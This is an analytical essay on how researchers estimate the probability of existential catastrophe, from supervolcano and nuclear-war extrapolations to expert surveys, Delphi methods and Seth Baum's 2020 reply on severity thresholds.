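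For biological warfare, the catalogue lists 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, an exponent of 0.41 and the same 10%. These inputs give about 6 × 10^-6 a year if the curve starts at one death, but the published figure is 5 × 10^-7. The catalogue must have left out at least one input, probably the share of wars in which anyone would use biological weapons.

The choice of a power law is a judgement. In a 2008 model of influenza, Ghalid Bagus assumed an exponential distribution, under which extreme events are much rarer than under a power law. If pandemics killed a million people on average, the chance under an exponential distribution that one killed more than a billion would be e^-1000, which is effectively zero. The same difficulty arises with solar storms. Beard and colleagues quote the geophysicist Jeffrey Love, who compared his own estimate for extreme storms with one based on a power law and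 concluded that the probability lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

### Supervolcanoes

The geological record makes extrapolation easier for volcanoes. In 2008 Bethan Harris put the chance of an eruption at the highest level of the volcanic explosivity index at 1% in the next 460 to 7,200 years. Dividing 1% by each period gives yearly rates of 2.2 × 10^-5 and 1.4 × 10^-6, equivalent to an average of one eruption about every 46,000 and 720,000 years respectively. Harris also gave a 75% chance of such an eruption in the next million years, which matches the lower rate almost exactly.

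Tonn and Stiefel cited Harris for a rate of 2 × 10^-5 a year, which is near the top of the range and 14 times the rate implied by the 75%. Rowe and Beard record this estimate without a range, so a reader would not know that Harris's figures also allow a much lower number. The philosopher Phil Torres also used the high end in 2016, when he wrote that an eruption capable of causing a volcanic winter happens about once every 50,000 years.

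Pamlin and Armstrong's threshold figure for supervolcanoes, 0.002% in the next hundred years, is far lower than the 0.014% a century given by Harris's lowest rate or the 0.2% given by Tonn and Stiefel's. Written as a decimal, 0.002% is 2 × 10^-5, which is Tonn and Stiefel's figure for a single year, so the low figure may be a yearly rate mistaken for a rate per century. Pamlin and Armstrong may also have meant a larger eruption than Harris did.

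These estimates involve judgement because researchers have to interpret old deposits. Beard and colleagues report that researchers on existential risk often cite a 1990 estimate by the volcanologist Robert Decker, which many volcanologists consider pessimistic. Even so, the sixteenfold range in Harris's figures is small compared with the disagreements about the risks from laboratories or nuclear war.

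### Missing disasters and near misses

Because of the anthropic shadow, disasters that leave nobody to record them are missing from the historical record. Suppose that a disaster has a probability P of happening in some period, and that observers exist afterwards with a probability Q if it happens. Among the histories that contain observers, the share that include the disaster is:

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

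If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the share is only 9%, so observers who took their own past as typical would badly underestimate the danger. If Q is 90%, the share is 47% and the distortion hardly matters. The shadow is therefore irrelevant to laboratory infections and slight for most eruptions, but serious for the events relevant to estimating extinction risk.

How to correct for this selection effect depends on whether people take their own existence for granted. If they do, their survival is no evidence about the risk from a hazard that would have killed everyone. If they treat their existence as something that might not have happened, long survival is evidence of low risk in the usual way. David Manheim reviewed estimates for natural pandemics in 2018 and concluded that such selection effects make the link between past patterns and present risk very uncertain. Beard and colleagues report that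 he also thought air travel, dense cities and factory farms might have raised the risk above its historical level.

Near misses can partly fill the gap. Beard and colleagues describe Gordon Woo's proposal to include them, using an example in which the chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth is 0.4% each year. A century of records would probably contain no impact. But if astronomers also counted asteroids that passed within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre, a target with 100 times the area, they would expect about 40 in a century (ignoring the pull of the Earth's gravity). A count between 34 and 46 would put the yearly risk of an impact between 0.34% and 0.46%, close to the true 0.4%.

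This works because geometry gives the chance that a near miss could have been a hit, whereas for nuclear war someone has to judge that chance. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, considered several pathways to nuclear war and, according to Rowe and Beard, concluded that the first 66 years of the nuclear age had carried a 61% chance of one, or about 1.4% a year. Since no nuclear war happened, the figure is a judgement about how lucky the world was, and anyone using it as a forecast would need to update it on those 66 years without a nuclear war.

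Finding more near misses doesn't necessarily mean the risk is higher. Suppose historians know of ten in 60 years, and newly opened archives reveal another twenty. Near misses are then three times as common as they thought, but all thirty passed without a war, so each looks less likely to lead to war. The new cases should raise the estimate only if they came closer to disaster than the historians would have expected.

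Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* compares each year of deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but 1962 came close to heads. The paper uses the Concorde airliner to show how to learn from such near misses. Concorde had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire. Before then, its tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had pierced a tank. Engineers could have estimated the probabilities of the remaining steps, a fire and then a crash, from experience with other aircraft.

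There is no comparable fleet for nuclear war, so Hellman bases his estimates on the people who were present. The captain of one Soviet submarine near Cuba reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. Because one of the two men wanted to use the weapon, Hellman suggests a probability of around 25% that they would have fired it. In Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American general's order because he feared it would lead to combat with Russian troops. Hellman initially puts the chance that the British general would have agreed to the order at 50%, since one of the two generals thought it worth the risk.

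## Beard, Rowe and Fox's ratings of ten methods, 2020

Recalculating an estimate shows which of its inputs are guesses, but not whether another method would have done better. Beard and colleagues took up that wider question. They collected 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard, sorted the methods behind them into ten types and rated each type. A work that makes claims about several hazards has several entries, so there are fewer publications than claims. (The text also refers to 66 sources, though the entries run to 67.)

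### Four criteria and ten ratings

They rated each method on four criteria, with three questions under each:

- Rigour: Can the method draw on many kinds of information and expertise? Does it have a suitable way of turning them into a judgement? How easily can it take in new information or combine several judgements?
- Uncertainty: Can people using it state how confident they are? Does it tend to ignore or compound sources of uncertainty? Does it help them find and overcome bias?
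- Accessibility: How much time does it take? How much expertise does it need? What else might stop a small research group from using it?
- Utility: Do scientists and other people find the results credible? Are the numbers useful? Does the method give any further insight into the risk and how to manage it?

The scale runs from Very Low to High, and some ratings fall between two levels. An asterisk marks a rating that the reviewers were less sure about. Beard and colleagues give these results:

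| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical approaches | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low | Overall risk |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space, particle physics, asteroids |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* | Nuclear war, AI |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* | Nothing yet |
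| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very Low | High | Climate, pandemics, asteroids |
| Individual judgement | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low | Overall risk, climate, asteroids, nuclear war |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low | AI, nuclear war, overall risk |
| Weighted aggregation | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low | Nothing yet |
| Structured elicitation | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* | Pandemics, nuclear war, overall risk |
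| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low | Overall risk |

Every method scores Low or worse on at least one criterion. The reviewers say that adapted models, Bayesian networks and structured elicitation score highest overall, and that toy models and surveys do best among the more accessible methods. The table contradicts the second claim, because fault trees match surveys on three criteria and score higher on utility.

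The order also depends on how much each criterion counts. Suppose Very Low is worth 0 points, Low 1, Medium 2 and High 3, with split ratings halfway between. With equal weights, adapted models get 9 points out of 12, Bayesian networks 8.5 and structured elicitation 7.5, the same top three the reviewers chose. If accessibility counts double, as it might for someone working alone, eight of the ten methods score between 8 and 9.5 out of 15, and toy models overtake structured elicitation. Beard and colleagues say that the importance of each criterion depends on the context, so the table is a poor guide to which method is best overall.

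### From climate models to the doomsday argument

Adapting a large-scale model means using one built for another purpose to study an extreme outcome. Rowe and Beard describe three estimates of catastrophic climate change that start from the IPCC's work. Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan amended the IPCC's emissions scenarios and found a 5% chance of more than 5°C of warming within eight decades. Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman worked from the uncertainty the IPCC reports, and put the chance of eventual warming of 6°C at 3% or more with low to medium emissions and around 10% with medium to high emissions. Ian Dunlop and David Spratt added feedbacks they thought the IPCC had left out, such as thawing permafrost, and arrived at a 50% chance of more than 4°C.

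The method scores High on everything except accessibility because it inherits the quality of the original model. But few of these models were designed to study catastrophes, so the worst outcomes appear only at the edges of their results, where experts disagree about whether they are real dangers or failures of the model. Beard and colleagues want only people who understand a model deeply to adapt it. They are sceptical of quick corrections and of predictions that, like Wagner and Weitzman's, rest only on a model's stated uncertainty.

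The High ratings for Bayesian networks therefore describe the method at its best. It had no record in this field to count against it, whereas the reviewers mark down surveys and individual judgements partly for how researchers have used them. An individual who had trained in judging uncertainty, set out their reasons and gave a range would presumably deserve better than Very Low for uncertainty.

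Toy models score Low on three criteria, mainly because a clear calculation can look more objective than it is. Beard and colleagues also warn about the common mistake of combining two ranges by multiplying their lows together and their highs together. If each input has a 90% range whose top is ten times its bottom, this method gives a range that spans a factor of 100. If the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the correct 90% range for their product spans a factor of only about 26, because both inputs are rarely extreme in the same direction.

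Analytical approaches have the lowest ratings. They use no evidence about particular hazards, and the best known is the doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter, Richard Gott and John Leslie developed in several versions. Gott's version assumes that the present is a random moment in human history. If r is the share of that history already over, then:

years left = years so far × (1 − r) ÷ r

There is a 2.5% chance that r is above 0.975, in which case the future will be shorter than 1/39 of the past. With a past of 200,000 years, Gott's calculation gives a 2.5% chance that humanity will end within about 5,100 years.

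Other versions count people instead of years. If 100 billion people have been born so far, and our place among all human births is random, there is a 95% chance that fewer than 1.9 trillion more will be born. At 130 million births a year, 1.9 trillion births would take about 15,000 years. The same reasoning applied to years gives a 95% chance that humanity has less than 3.8 million years left. The answers differ because births are far more frequent now than for most of the past.

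The estimates for the next century are just as far apart. Gott's assumption implies a risk of about 0.05%. Fergus Simpson's 2016 version gives 0.2% a year, which compounds to 18% over a century, though Beard and colleagues report it as 20%. Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of existential risk estimates, adds that Simpson was writing about global catastrophe, which doesn't necessarily mean extinction.

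A third version uses Bayes' theorem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that only 200 billion people will ever live, and a 95% chance that 200 trillion will. A random person is a thousand times more likely to be among the first 200 billion in the smaller population than in the larger one, so learning that they are among the first 200 billion raises the 5% to 98%. Critics reply that a larger population also gives any particular person a thousand times more chances to exist, which exactly cancels the effect. The disagreement is again about whether people should take their own existence for granted.

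The calculation uses no facts about nuclear weapons or viruses, but Beard and colleagues still consider the argument useful as a source of priors. They found little else in this category. Several authors cite a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani for an estimate based on the apparent absence of alien civilisations, but Pisani never published it and the reviewers could not find a copy online.

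### Are most estimates opinions?

Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources rested at least partly on somebody's subjective opinion, with no direct appeal to particular models, data or analytical arguments. That is 30 sources, whether the total is 66 or 67, and so a minority, although readers of this literature can easily conclude that most estimates rest on personal judgement.

The share changes a good deal with the unit of counting. The 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom has five entries, and going by the entry numbers in Aird's database, Pamlin and Armstrong's report has ten. These two publications therefore probably account for half of the 30. Aird also lists separately the estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe, leaving out figures for lesser events such as a nuclear war of any size, and marks which of them come from the 2020 review. Combining these sources gives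 four rough counts:

| What is counted | Based on opinion | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries in the review | 30 | 66 or 67 | 45% |
| Publications behind the entries | 17 | 53 | 32% |
| Figures for existential catastrophe | 24 | 32 | 75% |
| Publications behind those figures | 7 | 14 | 50% |

The last two rows list the surveys, Pamlin and Armstrong's figures, a forecasting website and the personal estimates by Rees and Bostrom as opinions. "Most" is therefore wrong for the 67 claims as a whole but right for the probabilities given for existential catastrophe itself. Past events are useful mainly for estimating lesser disasters.

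Estimates based on judgement would also be a majority if the definition of judgement included calculations with at least one guessed factor. Hellman's estimate, Fouchier's and the two by Millett and Snyder-Beattie are all of this kind. Adding these four would bring the count from 30 to 34, just over half, unless the 30 already include them.

All five sources on AI relied at least partly on opinion. One is a fault tree by Seth Baum, Anthony Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy, but the probabilities a fault tree needs for its components can come from opinion. Extrapolation would not have helped much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal observes that there are too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems rather than the future ones people fear.

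### Confidence, crowds and averages

Opinions can be good evidence when the people who hold them are well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true. Beard and colleagues found that few of those who gave subjective probabilities reported any training in calibration or stated how uncertain they were. Most gave a precise number and hedged it with vague language. The reviewers add that overconfidence is a particular problem when people's names are attached to a figure.

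Pooling opinions might help, because individual errors can cancel out. If each of 101 people has an independent 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one person, that falls to 60%. But if each person has only a 40% chance, answering independently rather than copying lowers the majority's accuracy from 40% to about 2%.

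Surveys of existential risk are far from the favourable case, in which experts judge independently and are more often right than wrong. Researchers often run these surveys at conferences, among people who know one another and have read the same papers. Anonymous online surveys would reduce direct influence, but respondents would still have years of reading in common. Nor does anyone know whether experts on this subject are right more often than not.

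The results of AI surveys can be hard to compare, as two early examples show. According to Rowe and Beard, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom approached 550 people with backgrounds in AI, mostly through conferences and a Greek professional association, and 170 replied. Respondents were asked to assume that human-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The mean probability they gave the worst outcome, existential catastrophe, was 18%. In 2017 Katja Grace and colleagues reported answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median probability these researchers gave an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5%.

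The gap between 18% and 5% doesn't show that the two groups disagreed. If eight people out of ten say 5% and two say 70%, their median is 5% and their mean is 18%. Neither survey gave an end date for the outcome, so neither number is an estimate of the risk by 2100. Both surveys predate today's AI systems and are now more informative about survey methods than about the risk.

Beard and colleagues exempt only the survey by Grace and colleagues from their complaints about weak statistics and narrow samples. Aird notes, however, that small changes in the wording of its questions led to inconsistent answers about when advanced AI would arrive. The sample represented machine learning but not the whole field of AI.

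Another problem appears when someone takes medians for two steps and multiplies them. Imagine three experts who estimate the chance that superintelligent AI is built and the chance that it causes extinction if it is:

| Expert | It is built | Extinction if built | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

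Multiplying the two medians gives 0.25, but the median of the experts' own products is 0.09. The error can also go in the other direction. Pairing the same six numbers differently can give a median product as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.45, so readers can't work it out from the published medians. Using means doesn't solve the problem, since here they multiply to 0.235, while the mean of the three products is about 0.12. Researchers can avoid the error by multiplying each person's answers before summarising the group's.

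### Weights, rounds and markets

Weighted aggregation gives some people's answers more influence than others, whereas a survey normally counts everyone equally. In Roger Cooke's "classical" approach, experts first answer test questions whose answers are known or easy to find out, and those who do well get more weight. If an expert with a weight of 0.8 says 1% and another with a weight of 0.2 says 10%, the weighted average is 2.8%, compared with a simple average of 5.5%.

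Several studies show that Cooke's approach to weighted aggregation beats simple averaging on ordinary questions. Beard and colleagues nevertheless rate weighted aggregation no higher than surveys on any criterion, because nobody can test experts on past extinctions. An expert could prove skilled at predicting AI milestones over the next year, but there is no evidence of how far that skill extends to predictions about the next century.

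The alternatives have problems too. Experts can rate one another, though reputation may be a poor guide to accuracy. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall instead asked experts on ice sheets the same question twice, two years apart, and didn't let them look up their first answers. An expert whose answers changed might have been guessing, or might have learned something in between.

The Good Judgement Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, recruited over 2,000 people to forecast world events and called the best of them "superforecasters". It measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which for a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, although Beard and colleagues write that the project gave more weight to people with the highest scores. Superforecasters did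 better than intelligence professionals, but their accuracy fell markedly for events more than a year away.

The score is also nearly useless for comparing forecasts of very rare events. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% scores 0.00000001. The second score is better, but by too little to matter in an average over many questions, even though the forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred.

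Structured elicitation tries to improve people's answers instead of weighting them. The Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, works like this:

1. Each expert answers the questions separately.
2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Experts with extreme answers have to justify them.
3. The experts revise their answers, and the facilitator may repeat the process.

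A variant known as the IDEA protocol lets experts discuss their reasons directly, then collects final answers anonymously and doesn't press for consensus.

Beard and colleagues like these techniques because experts have to give reasons and can learn from people in other fields. But agreement among the experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who says 10% when everyone else says 0.1% can avoid extra work by agreeing with them. Rowe and Beard describe a Delphi study of how hepatitis C progresses that the researchers considered a failure because the experts never reached agreement. For existential risk, Rowe and Beard would consider such a result useful, because people in the field tend to overstate their confidence.

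As of 2020, nobody had used the Delphi technique to quantify existential risk. Among the nearest examples, which were looser, was unpublished work in which David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many said this could not happen. Manheim pointed to other natural catastrophes, asked for a fundamental reason why disease was different, and had them imagine what such a disease would be like. Afterwards, only one still thought it impossible, because public health measures would always stop it. Beard and colleagues present this as a way to get better information. It may well be, but the experts changed their minds after Manheim had argued for one side, so their agreement is partly a result of his arguments.

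Another example is an estimate of the risk of nuclear war that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from superforecasters. The data behind it are private, and the review cites a comment in an online discussion, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*.

Prediction markets get people to reveal their beliefs by trading. If a contract pays £1 when an event happens, and traders put the chance at 3%, its price should be about 3p. This fails for extinction because nobody would be left to collect the money. A contract that pays if humanity survives also fails. Its buyers can ignore the outcomes in which they lose, so it should trade as though survival were certain. Correcting a wrong price also earns very little over long periods, because at 5% interest, £1 in eighty years is worth about 2p today.

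The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by awarding points instead of money and asking people to answer its question about extinction by 2100 in good faith. According to Aird, the median answer in July 2019 was 1% and the mean was 8%, which suggests that a minority gave much higher figures. Beard and colleagues think markets would work better for related events that traders would survive, such as a large asteroid passing closer than the Moon.

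### The same methods graded twice

Two of the three reviewers had already published a ratings table. In 2018, Rowe and Beard graded eight methods from Low to High on rigour, ability to handle uncertainty, simplicity, and ease of communicating and using the results. Six of the eight have a close counterpart in the 2020 table, and for those the arrows show the change:

| Method in 2018 | Rigour | Uncertainty | Simplicity → accessibility | Communication → utility |
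|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | High → Low | Low → Low | High → High | Medium → Low |
| Individual opinion | Low → Low/Medium | High → Very Low | High → High | High → Low |
| Unstructured aggregation | Medium → Medium | Low → Low | High → Medium | High → Low |
| Cooke's classical approach | High → Low/Medium | High → Low | Medium → Low | Medium → Low |
| Delphi technique | High → High/Medium | High → Medium | Low → Low | High → Medium |
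| Prediction markets | Medium → Medium | Medium → Low | Medium → Medium | Medium → Low |
| Modelling (divided up in 2020) | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Superforecasting (divided up in 2020) | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Of the 24 ratings with a counterpart, eight stayed the same, one rose slightly and 15 fell. Individual opinion's rating for handling uncertainty fell from the top of the scale to the bottom.

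New definitions explain much of this. The 2018 rating for handling uncertainty depended partly on whether a method could still produce useful results when little was known, and one person can always supply a number. The 2020 rating depends on whether the method measures uncertainty and corrects bias, and an unexplained guess does neither. The last column changed from ease of communication to a broader test that includes credibility among scientists, and all six ratings in it fell. The 2020 scale also has an extra level at the bottom, and some categories of method are broader. Extrapolation is now rated together with toy models, and Cooke's approach with weaker kinds of weighting.

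The change in extrapolation's rigour is harder to explain this way. The reviewers' opinion of the method had hardly changed, since both papers conclude that it has "limited appeal" for estimating existential risk. Yet extrapolation scored High for rigour in 2018, when individual opinion scored Low, and in 2020 it ranks slightly below individual opinion. The new ranking also reverses the 2018 paper's hierarchy of evidence, which puts observed frequencies first and intuitive guesses last. The 2020 review doesn't discuss the reversal.

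If the same reviewers can move a method from High to Low in two years without much change of mind, other reviewers could probably disagree by at least as much. Beard and colleagues call their assessment informal and mention that some evaluators rated weighted aggregation more favourably than the final table does. Publishing each evaluator's ratings would have shown how much they disagreed. Rating each method's potential separately from its record would also have helped. Without these details, the reasons given for a rating are more useful to readers than the rating itself.

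### Better estimates that people don't use

The recommendations depend little on the exact ratings. Beard and colleagues don't recommend any method for every purpose. Researchers at the time mostly chose a method according to the hazard they were studying, but the reviewers would rather researchers considered their resources and what the estimate is for. The reviewers want much more structured elicitation, and suggest it for any update of Pamlin and Armstrong's figures and for AI risk, where unstructured surveys were the norm. Forecasting tournaments began attempting something like this in 2022.

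Beard, Rowe and Fox also ask authors to explain their reasoning and state their uncertainty, as the IPCC does. This takes little effort, and they think authors avoid it mainly to protect their reputations. Admitting uncertainty may make an author seem less credible, and explaining a calculation makes its mistakes easier to find.

Beard and colleagues' most serious charge, made in the original abstract, is that researchers often repeat poor estimates "despite the existence of better ones". They don't count how often this happens, but some anecdotal evidence supports them. In *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), the post that introduced the database, Aird reports that he had seen the figures from Sandberg and Bostrom's informal survey many times, but had never seen most of the other estimates in the review's appendix. He also believes that the survey influenced a career change he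 made. The person who started the online discussion about existential risk had been using a figure of 10%, and could offer no better source for it than the same survey.

The appendix also wrongly states that the survey gave no time frame for its figures on particular hazards. As Aird points out, Sandberg and Bostrom had asked about disasters before 2100.

This evidence supports the first half of the charge, that weak estimates circulate. Whether better ones existed depends on the hazard. The appendix lists two supervolcano estimates later than Decker's pessimistic 1990 figure, but for AI the only estimates available were opinions, some from better surveys than others.

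## Baum's reply on severity, cost and use in decisions, 2020

Seth Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, and co-wrote the fault-tree study of false alarms. His *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, from October 2020, is a reply to the review by Beard and colleagues. Baum called the review excellent and added arguments about severity, the cost of good analysis, and when anyone needs the resulting number.

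### An event and its severity

Baum writes the probability of existential catastrophe from a given event as the same kind of product that links Pamlin and Armstrong's two figures for nuclear war:

P(existential catastrophe) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability of the initial event, and P2 is the probability that the resulting harm reaches the severity threshold. Baum also explains how to find P2. The analyst assumes that the event happens, draws up a probability distribution for its severity S, and calculates how much of the distribution lies at or above the threshold S_T:

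P2 = P(S ≥ S_T)

For this purpose Baum sets the threshold at the collapse of civilisation.

Beard and colleagues had described risk slightly differently, as the probability of a threat multiplied by its expected severity. The two measures can give different results. An event that always kills 500 million people has the same expected death toll as one with a 10% chance of killing 5 billion and a 90% chance of killing nobody. But if civilisation collapses at a billion deaths, P2 is zero for the first event and 10% for the second.

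Going by Aird's database, about 35 of the 67 claims in the 2020 review concern something short of existential catastrophe, so at best they estimate P1. Analysts can study initial events with the ordinary tools of risk analysis, such as event counts and fault trees. To estimate P2, they need to know how well the survivors would cope, which is a very different subject. In GCRI's work on nuclear war, Baum's group studied the probability of war by compiling 60 historical incidents, from a 1946 crisis over Iranian Azerbaijan to Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018. They also drew on fields from toxicology to sociology to study the severity but, according to GCRI's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, could study it only superficially.

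P2 is poorly understood even for asteroids, which have some of the best data on P1. In *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, Baum (2018) surveyed the literature and found that it focused on physical and environmental effects, although researchers recognised the human consequences as a major uncertainty. In a presentation on NASA's asteroid risk assessments, Mathias (2019) reported that the largest hazard came from global effects, and that the model of those effects was based entirely on assumptions. The modelled outcomes ranged from regional weather disruption to global extinction.

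Such assumptions can change the results considerably. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) quotes an average of 91 deaths a year from asteroids, about half of them from impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. The calculation assumes that asteroids well below 3 km across could cause one, although 3 km was the best estimate of the minimum size at the time. Smaller asteroids hit the Earth more often, so this assumption raises the expected number of deaths.

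### An uncertain threshold

An invented example shows how the parts of Baum's formula fit together. Suppose that some kind of war has a 1% chance of starting each year. If it starts, it has a 10% chance of killing 5 billion people, and otherwise it kills far fewer than a billion. Suppose also that nobody knows how many deaths would amount to an existential catastrophe, but 1 billion and 6 billion seem equally likely.

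- If the threshold is 1 billion, P2 is 10%.
- If the threshold is 6 billion, P2 is zero.
- Averaging the two gives a P2 of 5%, and an annual risk of 1% × 5% = 0.05%.

Over a century, the war itself has a 63% chance of happening, but the chance of an existential catastrophe is just under 5%.

In a discussion of Baum's reply, Aird pointed out that the threshold is uncertain as well as the severity, and suggested giving it its own probability distribution. Aird expected Baum to agree, and noted that analysts could instead combine both uncertainties in a single estimate of P2. Keeping them separate helps to avoid mistakes such as replacing the two possible thresholds with their average, 3.5 billion, which would put P2 at 10%, twice the correct figure.

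The example also assumes that the severity and the threshold are independent. But a war that killed 5 billion people would probably destroy much of what the survivors needed to rebuild, so fewer deaths might be enough to cause a permanent collapse. If the lower threshold always applied when 5 billion people died, P2 would be 10%.

Deaths are a crude measure of severity, since a death toll that ended civilisation in a war might not end it in a pandemic, which leaves infrastructure intact. Thresholds for lesser disasters also vary widely. *Extinction of the human species* mentions one definition of a global catastrophe that starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that starts at the deaths of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people.

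### Slow and simultaneous catastrophes

Baum adds that catastrophes happen at different speeds and can happen at the same time. His formula suits an asteroid impact, which has a date and a clear set of consequences, whereas climate change has no single starting event. An analyst could define P1 as the chance of passing some level of warming, but the harm would then depend on decades of adaptation and on the period over which the analyst counted deaths. Two billion deaths spread over 200 years come to 10 million a year, while about 60 million people now die each year from all causes. *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum, 2024) describes research as divided over whether climate change is a grave threat to civilisation or a relatively mild one.

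Some existential losses might not involve a catastrophic event at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of gradual institutional change that permanently deprives people of meaningful agency. If E is an existential outcome and C is a specified catastrophe, the total probability is:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E|C) + P(not C) × P(E|not C)

Baum's product covers only the part of the risk of E that comes from C. Suppose C has a 10% chance of happening this century and a 5% chance of leading to E if it does. If C doesn't happen, gradual change has a 1% chance of leading to E. C then contributes 0.5% and gradual change contributes 0.9%, so an analyst who calculated only P1 × P2 would miss nearly two thirds of the risk.

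Studying hazards one at a time can also miss risk. For example, two hazards might each have a 1% chance a year of killing 3 billion of the world's 8 billion people, where the threshold is 4 billion deaths. Neither can reach the threshold alone, so P2 is zero for both. But if both strike in the same year and each kills three eighths of the people alive at the time, about 4.9 billion die. The chance of this is 0.01% a year if the hazards are independent, and about 0.2% if one triggers the other a fifth of the time.

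Baum has studied several such combinations. In the 2018 paper, Baum considered the possibility that an asteroid exploding in the atmosphere could start a nuclear war if a government mistook the explosion for an attack. In *Double catastrophe*, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) examined what could happen if societal collapse interrupted a programme to cool the Earth with particles in the stratosphere. The Earth would lose that protection when people were least able to adapt. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) concludes that only a minority of known hazards could set off cascades leading to global or existential catastrophe, which suggests that analysts could start with a fairly short list.

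### Does a better estimate cost more?

Baum also went through the ten methods again and found that the easier ones tend to produce poorer results. Analysts who want a better estimate will therefore generally have to invest more in it. The 2020 ratings allow a rough test of this claim. The table below uses the same points as before, from 0 for Very Low to 3 for High, and adds up each method's scores for rigour, uncertainty and utility, for a maximum of 9:

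| Accessibility | Quality points for each method | Average |
|---|---|---|
| High | Analytical approaches 0, individual judgement 2.5, toy models 3 | 1.8 |
| Medium | Surveys 4, prediction markets 4, fault trees 5 | 4.3 |
| Low | Weighted aggregation 3.5, structured elicitation 6.5, Bayesian networks 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Very Low | Adapted large-scale models 9 | 9.0 |

Accessibility and quality have a strong negative correlation of −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The main exception is weighted aggregation, which is harder to use than a survey but scores slightly lower on quality.

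But this tests the reviewers' opinions, not the methods' accuracy, and those opinions changed. The same calculation gives a correlation of only −0.44 for Rowe and Beard's 2018 ratings of eight methods, with simplicity replacing accessibility and ease of communication replacing utility. Individual opinion, one of the simplest methods, scored as well as modelling. Baum's claim is plausible, since a large model takes more work than a guess, but the ratings don't measure how much the extra work improves accuracy.

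### When a decision needs a probability

Baum argues that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability of existential catastrophe. A more accurate estimate is worth pursuing only if it could affect what somebody does. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives the example of turning off the light when leaving a room. This saves money, very slightly reduces the risk from global warming and takes almost no effort, so no plausible estimate of the risk would change the decision.

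Nuclear power is a harder case because it can reduce the risk from climate change by replacing fossil fuels, but can also increase the risk of nuclear war by helping more countries acquire weapons. Unless energy conservation and renewable energy are clearly better options, analysts have to weigh these risks against each other, which requires estimating both risks and how much a new plant would change each.

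Baum's example of nuclear disarmament shows why P1 may not be enough. Nuclear weapons could make major wars rarer but more severe. Suppose the annual chance of a major war (P1) is 0.5% with nuclear weapons and 2% without them, and the chance that such a war would cause an existential catastrophe (P2) is 10% with them and 1% without them. The annual risk of existential catastrophe is then 0.05% with the weapons and 0.02% without them, so disarmament is safer. But if P2 without the weapons is 4%, the risk without them rises to 0.08%, and disarmament is more dangerous. Anyone who looked only at P1 would keep the weapons in both cases.

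The same example shows that a rough estimate can still be useful. With the other numbers fixed, the safer choice changes when P2 without the weapons passes 2.5%. If analysts could show that this value was between 0.1% and 2%, they would know which choice was safer, even though the top of that range is twenty times the bottom.

Analysts often can't tell in advance how much precision a decision will require. Formal methods can estimate the value of further information, but they also take work. GCRI suggests starting with a small, simple analysis and using it to judge whether a larger one would be worthwhile.

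Even a good analysis may have no audience among decision-makers. In many fields, decision-makers commission the analysis, but Baum says that work on global catastrophes often begins with the analyst's own concern. Government agencies usually deal with local and more probable risks, and the leaders of nuclear-armed states tend not to think in terms of risk analysis. Baum therefore wants analysts to work with decision-makers and study the institutions that constrain them. He admits that he has spent too much time on analysis and too little working with decision-makers.

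This is sensible advice for an expensive study, but estimates can also affect decisions their authors never considered, as Sandberg and Bostrom's survey affected Aird's choice of career. An analyst who doesn't know who will use an estimate can still state what it measures and how far to trust it.

### The answer from Beard, Rowe and Fox

In a short response, Beard, Rowe and Fox welcomed Baum's reply and said they broadly agreed with it. They had some concerns about definitions, because terms such as "existential catastrophe" can be normative as well as descriptive. Whether a disaster is bad enough to count as existential depends partly on what people value, not only on facts such as the number of deaths.

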